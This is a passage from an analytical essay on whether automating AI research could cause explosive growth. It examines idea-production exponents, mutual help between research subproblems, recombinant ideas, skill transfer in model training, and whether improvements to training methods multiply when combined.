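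For growth to explode, the help must also run in both directions. Suppose progress on memory has an effect of 2 on planning research, while progress on planning has no effect on memory research. The average cross effect is still 1, and both own effects are still −0.5. Memory grows as t^0.67, just as it would if nobody worked on planning. Planning grows as t^1.56, which is superlinear. But because planning doesn't speed up memory research in return, growth can't explode, however strong the one-way help is.

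For any number of subproblems, we can arrange the exponents in a table, or matrix, with one row and one column for each subproblem. If progress on one subproblem never makes research on another harder, growth explodes only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. Some mix of small improvements, such as 2% in memory and 1% in planning, raises research output in the same proportions, and the largest eigenvalue is the ratio of the rise in output to the rise in levels. If it is 0.8, that mix raises the output of memory research by 1.6% and of planning research by 0.8%, which is not enough to keep the levels growing at the same percentage rate. If it is 1.2, output rises by 2.4% and 1.2%, and percentage growth speeds up.

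If two subproblems have equal own effects, the largest eigenvalue is that own effect plus the square root of the product of the two cross effects. If either cross effect is zero, the other adds nothing to the eigenvalue. The threshold of 1 corresponds to an average of one further fission per fission in Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor.

Herd's mathematical case is stronger when there are many subproblems, because weak effects add up. If each subproblem again has an own effect of −1 and receives a cross effect of 0.5 from every other, two subproblems have an effective exponent of −0.5, as before. Five have an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, and six have 1.5, which gives explosive growth. Someone could therefore expect an explosion without believing that any single link between subproblems is strong.

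But the number of subproblems depends partly on how someone chooses to divide the work. Listing memory as two subproblems, "storage" and "retrieval", doesn't speed up research, so a longer list needs smaller exponents to describe the same field. Counting subproblems therefore can't show whether progress will accelerate without measurements of how much each one helps the others.

### Growing effort

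AI companies have not held their research effort constant. If effort grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at λn/(1 − φ). For symmetric subproblems, φ is again the sum of the own and cross effects.

Suppose λ is 1 and effort grows by 30% a year. With an own effect of −0.5 and no help from the others, each subproblem eventually grows by 20% a year. A cross effect of 1 triples that rate to 60%, but the rate is still constant, so progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart in both cases.

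A straight historical trend is therefore compatible with strong mutual help among subproblems. A forecaster who extends the trend may already be including that help, in which case adding extra progress for it would count it twice, unless there is reason to think the help is becoming stronger.

Estimates of φ carry a similar risk. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that a study of one field may overlook spillovers from adjacent fields and improvements in equipment. A researcher who studies memory alone might credit past memory research with gains that came from research on planning. An estimate for AI as a whole already includes the help its subproblems give one another, so adding a separate cross effect would count that help twice.

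### The unit changes the exponent

The value of φ depends on how we measure a technology. Suppose its level runs 1, 2, 3, 4 in successive years, so progress is linear and φ is 0. If we instead measure the same technology by the square of that level, we get 1, 4, 9, 16. Progress is now quadratic and φ is 0.5, although the researchers have done the same work.

In general, replacing A with A^k changes the exponent from φ to

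1 − (1 − φ)/k

Cubing the level would have raised φ from 0 to 0.67, and taking its square root would have lowered it to −1. With the same mutual help, growth as t^0.67 becomes t^1.33 if we square the level, so the same progress is sublinear in one unit and superlinear in the other. Anyone who calls progress superlinear therefore has to name the unit.

If performance is the product of two equal components, it is the square of either one, so squaring can also happen without an odd choice of unit. Performance can then accelerate even while research on both components slows down.

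The threshold at φ = 1 stays the same when A is raised to any positive power k, because (1 − φ)/k has the same sign as 1 − φ. No choice of power can therefore turn ordinary growth into an explosion. Taking the logarithm of A makes a bigger difference. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and φ falls from 1 to 0. The compute-equivalent gain and the capability index in the earlier invented example have this logarithmic relationship.

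Economists have to make the same choice. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define an idea as a proportional improvement, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. They add that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" When φ is 0.5 and effort is constant, exponential growth does get harder to achieve, even though the technology gains more units every year.

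Erdil and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether A should be a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. They suggest choosing the version that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires judging how the technology responds to effort, which is much of what the researcher wanted to find out.

### When the technology supplies the effort

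The returns to research, r, combine the two exponents:

r = λ/(1 − φ)

When effort and technology both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. It is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of researchers' cumulative input.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.7, so r is 2. If effort doubles at a steady pace, technology doubles twice for each doubling of effort. The extra progress depends on the extra effort. If effort stays constant, growth depends on φ alone, and each doubling of technology takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

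An r above 1 becomes decisive when progress itself increases the research effort. Imagine that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that A measures how efficiently they run. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L in the production function gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(λ + φ)

Growth explodes if λ + φ exceeds 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as r exceeding 1. In the example, the exponent rises from 0.7 to 1.3, and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before.

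The unit is no longer arbitrary here, because A must be proportional to the research effort it provides. Measuring progress by A² would double both r and the value that r must exceed.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that can do all AI research. It argues that software efficiency has probably been growing faster than research effort, which corresponds to an r above 1, so progress would accelerate even on fixed hardware. It also notes that fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training a new model can take months. Either obstacle would weaken the link between A and effective research effort. For instance, if effort rose only with the square root of A, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

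Automated research and mutual help between subproblems can together make growth explode even when neither would do so alone. This happens in the earlier example of memory and planning, with own effects of −0.5, if λ is 1. Without cross effects, r is 0.67, and growth doesn't explode even if AI systems do all the research. With cross effects of 1 and a constant number of human researchers, growth is only quadratic. With both these cross effects and fully automated research, r is 2 and growth explodes. Mutual help could therefore greatly affect growth after automation even if it causes no explosion beforehand.

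*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. The model also includes an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes when the technological and economic feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

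That result suggests that links between fields are important. However, in the simulation, AI systems do all of the software research and a share of the work in other fields, so the result doesn't show that spillovers between human research teams would be enough to accelerate progress.

### Ideas that combine

Another reason to expect strong mutual help is that inventors often make new ideas by combining old ones. A new way to store memories could be paired with any existing planner, and each successful pairing becomes a component for further inventions. A set of A ideas contains about A²/2 pairs, so φ would be 2 if research output were proportional to the number of pairs.

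In an example from the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all gives 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untested pairs, which give another 61 ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for the first few rounds, but there are 1.6 million new pairs to test by the fifth round and 153 million by the sixth.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar process to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people occasionally combine or modify the goods around them, and a very long period of slow change ends in a sudden takeoff. If AI research worked like this, steady progress so far would be poor evidence against a later takeoff.

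*Recombinant Growth*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1998), builds combinations into a model of economic growth and reaches a more restrained conclusion, that the main limit in the long run is people's capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. To illustrate this, the essay supposes that each test costs $1 million. An economy the size of America's in 2020, about $21 trillion, could then test at most 21 million pairs a year, even if it did nothing else. It could afford every pair in the fifth round but not in the sixth. From then on, growth depends on research spending, and more possible combinations add nothing. Weitzman's economy can keep growing exponentially because it reinvests part of its rising income in research.

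With a fixed budget, a laboratory's progress would eventually become linear. Suppose it can run 10,000 tests a year and 1% succeed. Once it has more than 10,000 untested pairs, it finds 100 useful ideas a year, however many pairs are waiting, so φ drops from 2 to 0.

Useful ideas also differ in quality, and people mostly want the best one. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats ideas as recipes. With N ingredients, each included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, most of which will be bad. Jones models each recipe's quality as a random draw, and the level of technology as the quality of the best recipe found so far.

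How fast the best recipe improves depends on how common outstanding recipes are, meaning how thick the tail of the quality distribution is. The table doubles the number of ingredients at each step and gives the quality that about one recipe in the whole set would exceed. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has the thinnest tail of the three. The exponential has a somewhat thicker tail, and the lognormal, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, has the thickest.

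| Ingredients | Recipes | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.8 | 13.9 | 117 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 7.0 | 27.7 | 1,150 |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 10.2 | 55.5 | 27,000 |

With the exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe doubles whenever the number of ingredients doubles. With the normal distribution, it eventually rises by about 41% each time. In both cases, if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows far faster, but the quality of the best one grows only exponentially because better recipes are increasingly rare. With the lognormal distribution, the percentage gain from each doubling gets larger, so quality grows faster than exponentially. Jones also gives an example with an extremely thin tail, the Gompertz distribution, for which the best recipe improves only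 linearly over time.

In Jones's model, researchers add ingredients according to the same idea production function, with φ below 1, so the number of ingredients grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does. If the number of researchers stays constant, the number of ingredients grows as t^(1/(1 − φ)), and so does the quality of the best combination under the exponential distribution. Combining ideas then gives no more acceleration than φ already provided.

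The model may still understate the resources that research takes. Adding an 80th ingredient to 79 others doubles the number of recipes, but Jones doesn't count the resources needed to test each new one. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if every test used resources, the number of tests needed would outgrow an exponentially rising budget, and progress would slow. Jones's result therefore requires researchers to rule out most bad combinations with few resources. AI systems might extend that ability, but no machine could check every combination, since 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe.

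Acceleration is more likely to come from the tail of the distribution. Normal distributions tend to arise when many small independent effects add up, and lognormal ones when they multiply. If the gains from AI methods multiply, outstanding combinations may be common enough for growth to speed up. Growth in the lognormal version of Jones's model is faster than exponential, even with constant effort, once φ for new ingredients exceeds 0.5.

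## Does training on one skill improve others?

Training a model on mathematics may also make it better at writing code. If skills generally help each other like this, that would seem to support premise 2. Researchers can test this directly by training models that differ only in their data. They sometimes find that other skills improve, and sometimes find interference, where training on one kind of data makes a model worse at other tasks.

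### From competition to mutual benefit

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code. Their models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts its data better. For a model that trains on equal amounts of two kinds of data, they fitted this formula:

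loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens, the small pieces of text, sound or image that the model reads. The average is what two separate models of the same size would achieve, each trained on one kind of data. C is the most the two kinds can help each other. The last two terms measure how much sharing a model hurts performance, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. A, B, α and β differ for each pair of kinds.

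Suppose C lowers the loss by 0.10 and sharing a model raises it by 0.15. The mixed model's loss is then 0.05 higher than the average of the separate models. If a larger model reduces the increase from sharing to 0.04, the mixed model's loss is 0.06 lower than the average. For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that reaching the crossover with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it did cross over.

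They tested this prediction on only one pair. Under the formula, mixing can never lower the loss by more than C, however large the model becomes, so competition can turn into mutual benefit without the benefit compounding.

### Languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure whether learning one language helps with another, it compares a model trained on two languages in equal parts with one trained only on the target language. A pair scores zero if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, which means the second language had no effect. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the second language typically interfered with learning the target language.

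Help between languages was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another didn't predict how much the other helped it (correlation −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but the help between Chinese and Farsi was unequal. In the growth equations, help between two subproblems can turn slowing progress into an explosion only if it runs in both directions. Languages aren't subproblems, but these results are a reason not to assume that help is mutual.

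Adding languages to a model tends to make it worse at each one, though the effect is smaller in larger models. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can maintain quality with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total. This is 32% less data per language, so the languages do help one another. But compute rises about 3.84-fold. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need four times the original compute, so combining them saves only about 4%.

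### Text, images and sound

In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar law to 268 experiments with text, images and audio. Images interfered strongly with audio, while audio had almost no effect on text or images. Text and images interfered with each other.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, estimated how well one kind of training data substitutes for another. For predicting web pages that mix text and pictures, a token of plain text helped as much as 1.34 tokens of such pages. For predicting image captions, it helped only as much as 0.013 caption tokens. They also found that training heavily on captions made models worse at text, and that this penalty was about the same at every model size they tried, up to 3.5 billion parameters, so larger models don't always avoid interference.

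When training on one kind of data improves a model's performance on another, the model may not be transferring any knowledge. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on equal parts text and images. Models trained with natural photographs were slightly worse at predicting text than a model trained on text alone, but those trained with plain coloured rectangles were better. The rectangles contain no information about English, so the improvement presumably came from some effect on the training process.

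Code, mathematics and science are closer to the separate skills in Herd's argument. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 open models trained on different mixtures of data. Mathematics data was associated with faster improvement on programming tests, while books and encyclopedias were associated with slower improvement. Code also appeared to be more useful alongside mathematics or science than on its own. These are associations between existing models, which used only a few distinct mixtures. However, the researchers then trained new models on the mixtures their formula rated best and worst, and the formula's ranking was correct.

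### Reinforcement learning on one subject

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the approaches that earn rewards more common. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject, and tested them on four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

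| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every number is positive, but the skills did not help each other equally. Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, while training on mathematics did little for logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, so reinforcement learning on almost any subject could bring out what it had learned.

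Other results support this explanation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but did little for less familiar subjects such as logic and tables. It also cites evidence that even spurious rewards can improve performance in mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

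The science gains may only show that the model learned to finish its answers properly. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer, and mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, still below chance.

Transfer also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the models' percentage scores before and after training.

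| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
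| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Mathematics training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and did the opposite to Gemma. We therefore can't use one number for every model to describe how much training on one skill helps another.

The same experiments also provide some of the better evidence that training on one skill can improve others. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics problems and kept the number of training steps the same. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 33.1% to 46.2%, and its planning score rose from 66.1% to 72.1%.

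Some of these gains may come from using existing abilities more reliably. Mathematics training roughly doubled Qwen's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem on the first try. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the trained model solved 83% at least once and the original solved 90%, a difference of only two problems. Training does sometimes widen the range of problems a model can solve. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the trained model solved 51% within 1,024 tries, compared with 34% for the original.

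### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

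As with memory and planning, these abilities may improve together because training runs get larger, rather than because one ability supports another. Suppose a company trains three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and each step adds 20 points in mathematics and 15 in programming. The two scores are perfectly correlated even if neither skill affects the other. Model size seems to explain part of the real pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension, which explained the largest share of the variation common to the tests, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

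### The mutualism model

Psychologists have faced the same puzzle for more than a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the traditional explanation is a general factor, g, that contributes to all of them. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an alternative called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and become correlated because each helps the others grow. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, they borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

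dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from the others.

If two abilities would each reach 1 alone and both values of M are 0.5, each ability levels off at 2, since 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2. If K instead varies from person to person, equally widely for both abilities, and a person's K for one ability is unrelated to their K for the other, the final abilities will still have a correlation of 0.8. Mutual help can therefore produce a strong correlation without any common cause.

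The example also shows that mutual help doesn't have to cause runaway growth. Here it doubles both abilities, and then they stop improving. These two abilities would grow without limit only if M were at least 1.

A single round of testing can't distinguish mutualism from a general factor, but repeated tests can help. If mutualism is right, people with larger vocabularies should later improve more at reasoning than others, and good reasoners should gain more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports both effects in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children tested three times. This is decent evidence for mutualism,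 though something else, such as good teaching, could still cause both a child's larger vocabulary and their later gains in reasoning.

### Testing mutualism in AI

AI researchers can run a stronger test because they can change one skill directly. They could train one model on mathematics and then programming, and train a copy on something unrelated before the same programming training. If mathematics helps a model learn programming, the first model should improve more during the programming training. Training the copy on something unrelated would help rule out a benefit from extra training of any kind.

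Yang and colleagues did much of this with their four subjects, comparing models trained on one subject and then another with models trained only on the second. Of the 12 possible sequences, five improved the score on the second subject and seven lowered it. The largest gain was 2.5 points, in science after mathematics, and the largest loss was 7.6 points, in logic after science. These results show little sign of mutualism, even though the models trained on two subjects had more training in total.

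*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a more favourable result for models trained both to draw simple scenes and to answer questions about them. The researchers removed a colour or shape, such as yellow, from the questions but kept it in the drawing training. The models couldn't answer questions about yellow at first, but once the researchers restored it to the questions, these models learned it faster than models that had seen it in neither task. Their accuracy while learning the missing colours and shapes was 13 to 27 percentage points higher on average. But training on questions about a colour didn't help models learn to draw it, and the benefit for shapes was small.

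So training on one skill can sometimes help a model learn another faster within a training run, using a method that people have already devised. If a laboratory finds that training on programming problems improves a model's mathematics, it gets a better model for the same compute. But its researchers don't necessarily find their next improvement sooner, although they could spend any compute they save on more experiments. Like the tests on agents, these training experiments don't record how long discoveries take, so they can't measure research spillover.

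## Do improvements to training methods multiply when combined?

Besides choosing data, developers design the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and they have improved both many times. People who measure this progress usually assume that the improvements multiply. If one method cuts the compute a model needs to a half and another cuts it to a third, using both should cut it to a sixth.

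*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this assumption. It treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), because the gain can depend on how much compute C a developer has. A new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

Exact multiplication neither supports nor weakens the argument that advances reinforce each other, because a steady supply of multiplicative gains produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If methods were complementary, their combined gain would be larger than the product of their separate gains, and the line could bend upwards.

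### Reverting parts of a modern model

Gundlach and colleagues started with a tiny transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters), and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

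| Component | Older version → newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which sets each unit's output | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding, which marks word order | sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation, which rescales signals | after each layer's calculation → before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root → cosine | under 1.05× |
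| Optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |

They then built a "Retro" transformer that resembled the original 2017 design, with the older activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule, but kept the modern optimiser. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient when they measured it.

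A second test used an older baseline, an LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time. If all the gains had multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

The second result adds little to the first. The predicted gain for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer is 6.1× (21.7 / 3.55), and the measured gain is 5.9× (7.9 / 1.33). These are close because the prediction already included a measurement of that step, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four components as in the first result.

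The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gain is calculated. The researchers got the 1.33× and 7.9× figures from lines they fitted to models of many sizes. They say in a footnote that individual training curves would instead give 2.7× and 5.9×, which would make the first shortfall much smaller (3.55× predicted, 2.7× measured).

The 2.7× figure is probably the fairer comparison, because the gains for single components apparently also came from training curves. The 1.33× figure depends on extending the fitted lines well below their data, since the lines used only training runs of at least 10^16 arithmetic operations and a modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15. Those runs also used 40 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the single-component experiments.

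### Removing a part and adding a part

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A modern car fitted with the engine of a Model T, an early Ford, may run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the rest of the machine. Repeating this with every other part would exaggerate how much each one had contributed to progress. The analogy describes parts that need one another, which makes them complements, so the gains they call "sub-multiplicative" can still be consistent with mutual reinforcement.

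Two invented pairs of components show why the direction of the experiment matters. In both pairs, a model has an efficiency of 1 with neither component and 2 with both. One pair is complementary, meaning that each component achieves little alone, and the other is redundant, meaning that the two components do much the same job.

| | Efficiency with either one alone | Gain predicted by removing each | Gain predicted by adding each | Actual gain |
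|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 1.1 | 3.3× | 1.2× | 2× |
| Redundant | 1.8 | 1.2× | 3.2× | 2× |

Suppose two complementary components raise efficiency from 1 to 2 together, but either alone raises it only to 1.1. Removing either from the finished system cuts efficiency from 2 to 1.1, so each appears to provide a 1.82× gain, and multiplying the two gives 3.3×. Adding either to the old system appears to provide only a 1.1× gain, and multiplying those gives about 1.2×. If the components are instead redundant, each looks nearly worthless when removed but appears to provide a 1.8× gain when added. Multiplying the separate gains can therefore overstate the total when complementary components are removed from the finished system or when redundant ones are added to the old system.

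A single ratio describes both cases:

interaction factor = (both × neither) / (first only × second only)

The factor is 1 if the gains multiply exactly. It is 1.65 for the complementary pair and 0.62 for the redundant pair. The total gain estimated by removal is the actual total times this factor, and the total estimated by addition is the actual total divided by it. Taking the logarithm of the factor gives the four-score formula used earlier for agents.

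Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested parts by removing them. It is slightly unclear which activation function their baseline used, because the appendix lists the older GeLU but also describes the baseline as identical to the modern transformer, which uses SwiGLU. Either way, the baseline had modern positional encoding and normalisation, which account for most of the predicted gain. The prediction was too high, as we should expect if the parts are complementary.

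The same reasoning works for four parts. If we upgrade the Retro transformer one part at a time, the gains from the four steps must multiply to the measured total of 2.7×. If each part's gain were as large at its own step as it is in the finished model, the total would be 3.55×. So, on balance, the parts help less when some of the others are missing.

This conclusion is inferred from the experiment's design, and Gundlach and colleagues don't state it in these terms. A direct test would add each modern part separately to the Retro transformer. If the parts are complements, the product of those gains should be less than 2.7×.

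Apart from the learning rate, the settings stayed as they were for the modern transformer, so an old component might do badly because the settings didn't suit it. Some of the apparent complementarity would then be between components and settings rather than between components.

Even if the four parts are complements, together they made this small model at most 2.7 times as efficient. Complementarity affects how we divide the credit among them, but it can't increase the measured total.

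### Overlapping improvements in Rainbow

An older experiment in reinforcement learning shows that adding parts can give the opposite result. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari games from screen images. Its main measure was the median score across 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the average score of a human expert.

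DQN scored 79%. Double Q-learning, which stops the program from overestimating how well its actions will turn out, raised this to 117%. Adding prioritised replay (learning more often from surprising experiences) to double Q-learning raised the score to 140%, and adding a different network layout called dueling instead raised it to 151%. Two other improvements, each added separately to plain DQN, gave 118% and 164%.

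Multiplying these five gains predicts a score of about 560%, and adding up the percentage points predicts 298%. Rainbow scored 223%, even with a sixth improvement, multi-step learning, that these predictions leave out. The comparison is rough because some of the separate scores came from earlier publications with different settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the improvements' benefits partly overlap.

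Hessel and colleagues also removed each part from the finished program in turn. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning caused a large drop in the median score, but removing double Q-learning made little difference. They suggest that Rainbow had little need for double Q-learning, which is meant to correct overestimates of future rewards. Rainbow could only predict totals between −10 and +10, and the true totals were often higher than 10, so it tended to underestimate them anyway.

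*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes from Rainbow that improvements are often complementary because they repair different failures. This is true of some of Rainbow's parts, and the combination matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play instead of 200 million. But double Q-learning, which was valuable on its own, added little to the complete program. The textbook also mentions later work arguing that smaller tests can reveal different interactions.

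### Adding changes to language models

An improvement can depend so much on the setup it was first tested in that it disappears in a different one. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one setting and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. One of their explanations was that the changes had relied on details of the original experiments.

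In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. They compared a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 variants, using the same data and settings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two variants were clearly better. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

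Their results include all four scores for one pair of changes. Both alter attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer uses. QK-norm rescales the signals that attention compares, and selective attention reduces the influence of distracting tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 12 benchmarks in per cent and the interaction in percentage points.

| Parameters | Neither | QK-norm only | Selective attention only | Both | Interaction |
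|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 48.29 | 48.82 | 48.74 | 48.52 | −0.75 |
| 3 billion | 49.89 | 51.29 | 50.97 | 51.08 | −1.29 |

Each change helped, but using both was no better than using QK-norm alone. The two changes seem redundant, which makes sense because they alter the same mechanism. The evidence isn't conclusive. Repeated runs of the smaller standard model had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, which puts the first interaction about two standard errors from zero, and the researchers didn't measure the variation at the larger size.

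A smaller experiment points towards complementarity. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) added four changes separately to a model with 70 million parameters. They reduced its loss by 0.020, 0.002, 0.013 and 0.012, a total of 0.047. Adding all four together reduced it by 0.053. When changes are added to a model, as they were here, complements should produce a combined gain larger than the sum of their separate gains.

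However, the excess is only 0.006, which could easily be chance. Grigorev suggests that gating, which lets the model turn down the output of individual parts of attention, may help mainly when QK-norm is also present. Zhao and colleagues tested that combination in their larger model, where it scored 48.55%, slightly below the 48.82% for QK-norm alone. They measured benchmark accuracy instead of loss, so the two results can both be right.

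Interactions are also easy to measure wrongly. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing a component changed the benefit of a particular treatment of the data. The first estimate of the interaction was −0.69. The researchers noticed that the models with and without the component had started from different random values in 53 of their 140 shared blocks of parameters, even though both used the same random seed. Once they copied the starting values across, the estimate became +0.07, which was within the margin of error of zero.

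Many reports give only the combined gain from several improvements, so they can't show whether the separate gains multiplied. For example, *Apertus* (2025) describes a project that tested changes separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones in a model with 3 billion. The larger model needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a well-tuned standard design, a gain of roughly 1.4× to 1.7×. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy found 20 ways to speed up the training of a small model in 700 experiments, and that together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

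### Optimisers and well-tuned baselines

The gains from a new method can also be redundant with those from ordinary tuning. Researchers have often claimed that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after tuning each carefully. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

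Part of the new optimiser's original advantage came from comparing a tuned version of it with a poorly tuned AdamW. A developer who tunes AdamW properly gets some of the benefit without changing optimiser, so the gain from tuning and the reported gain from the new optimiser don't multiply. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, recommends giving every method a comparable tuning budget for this reason.

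### Records for training a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

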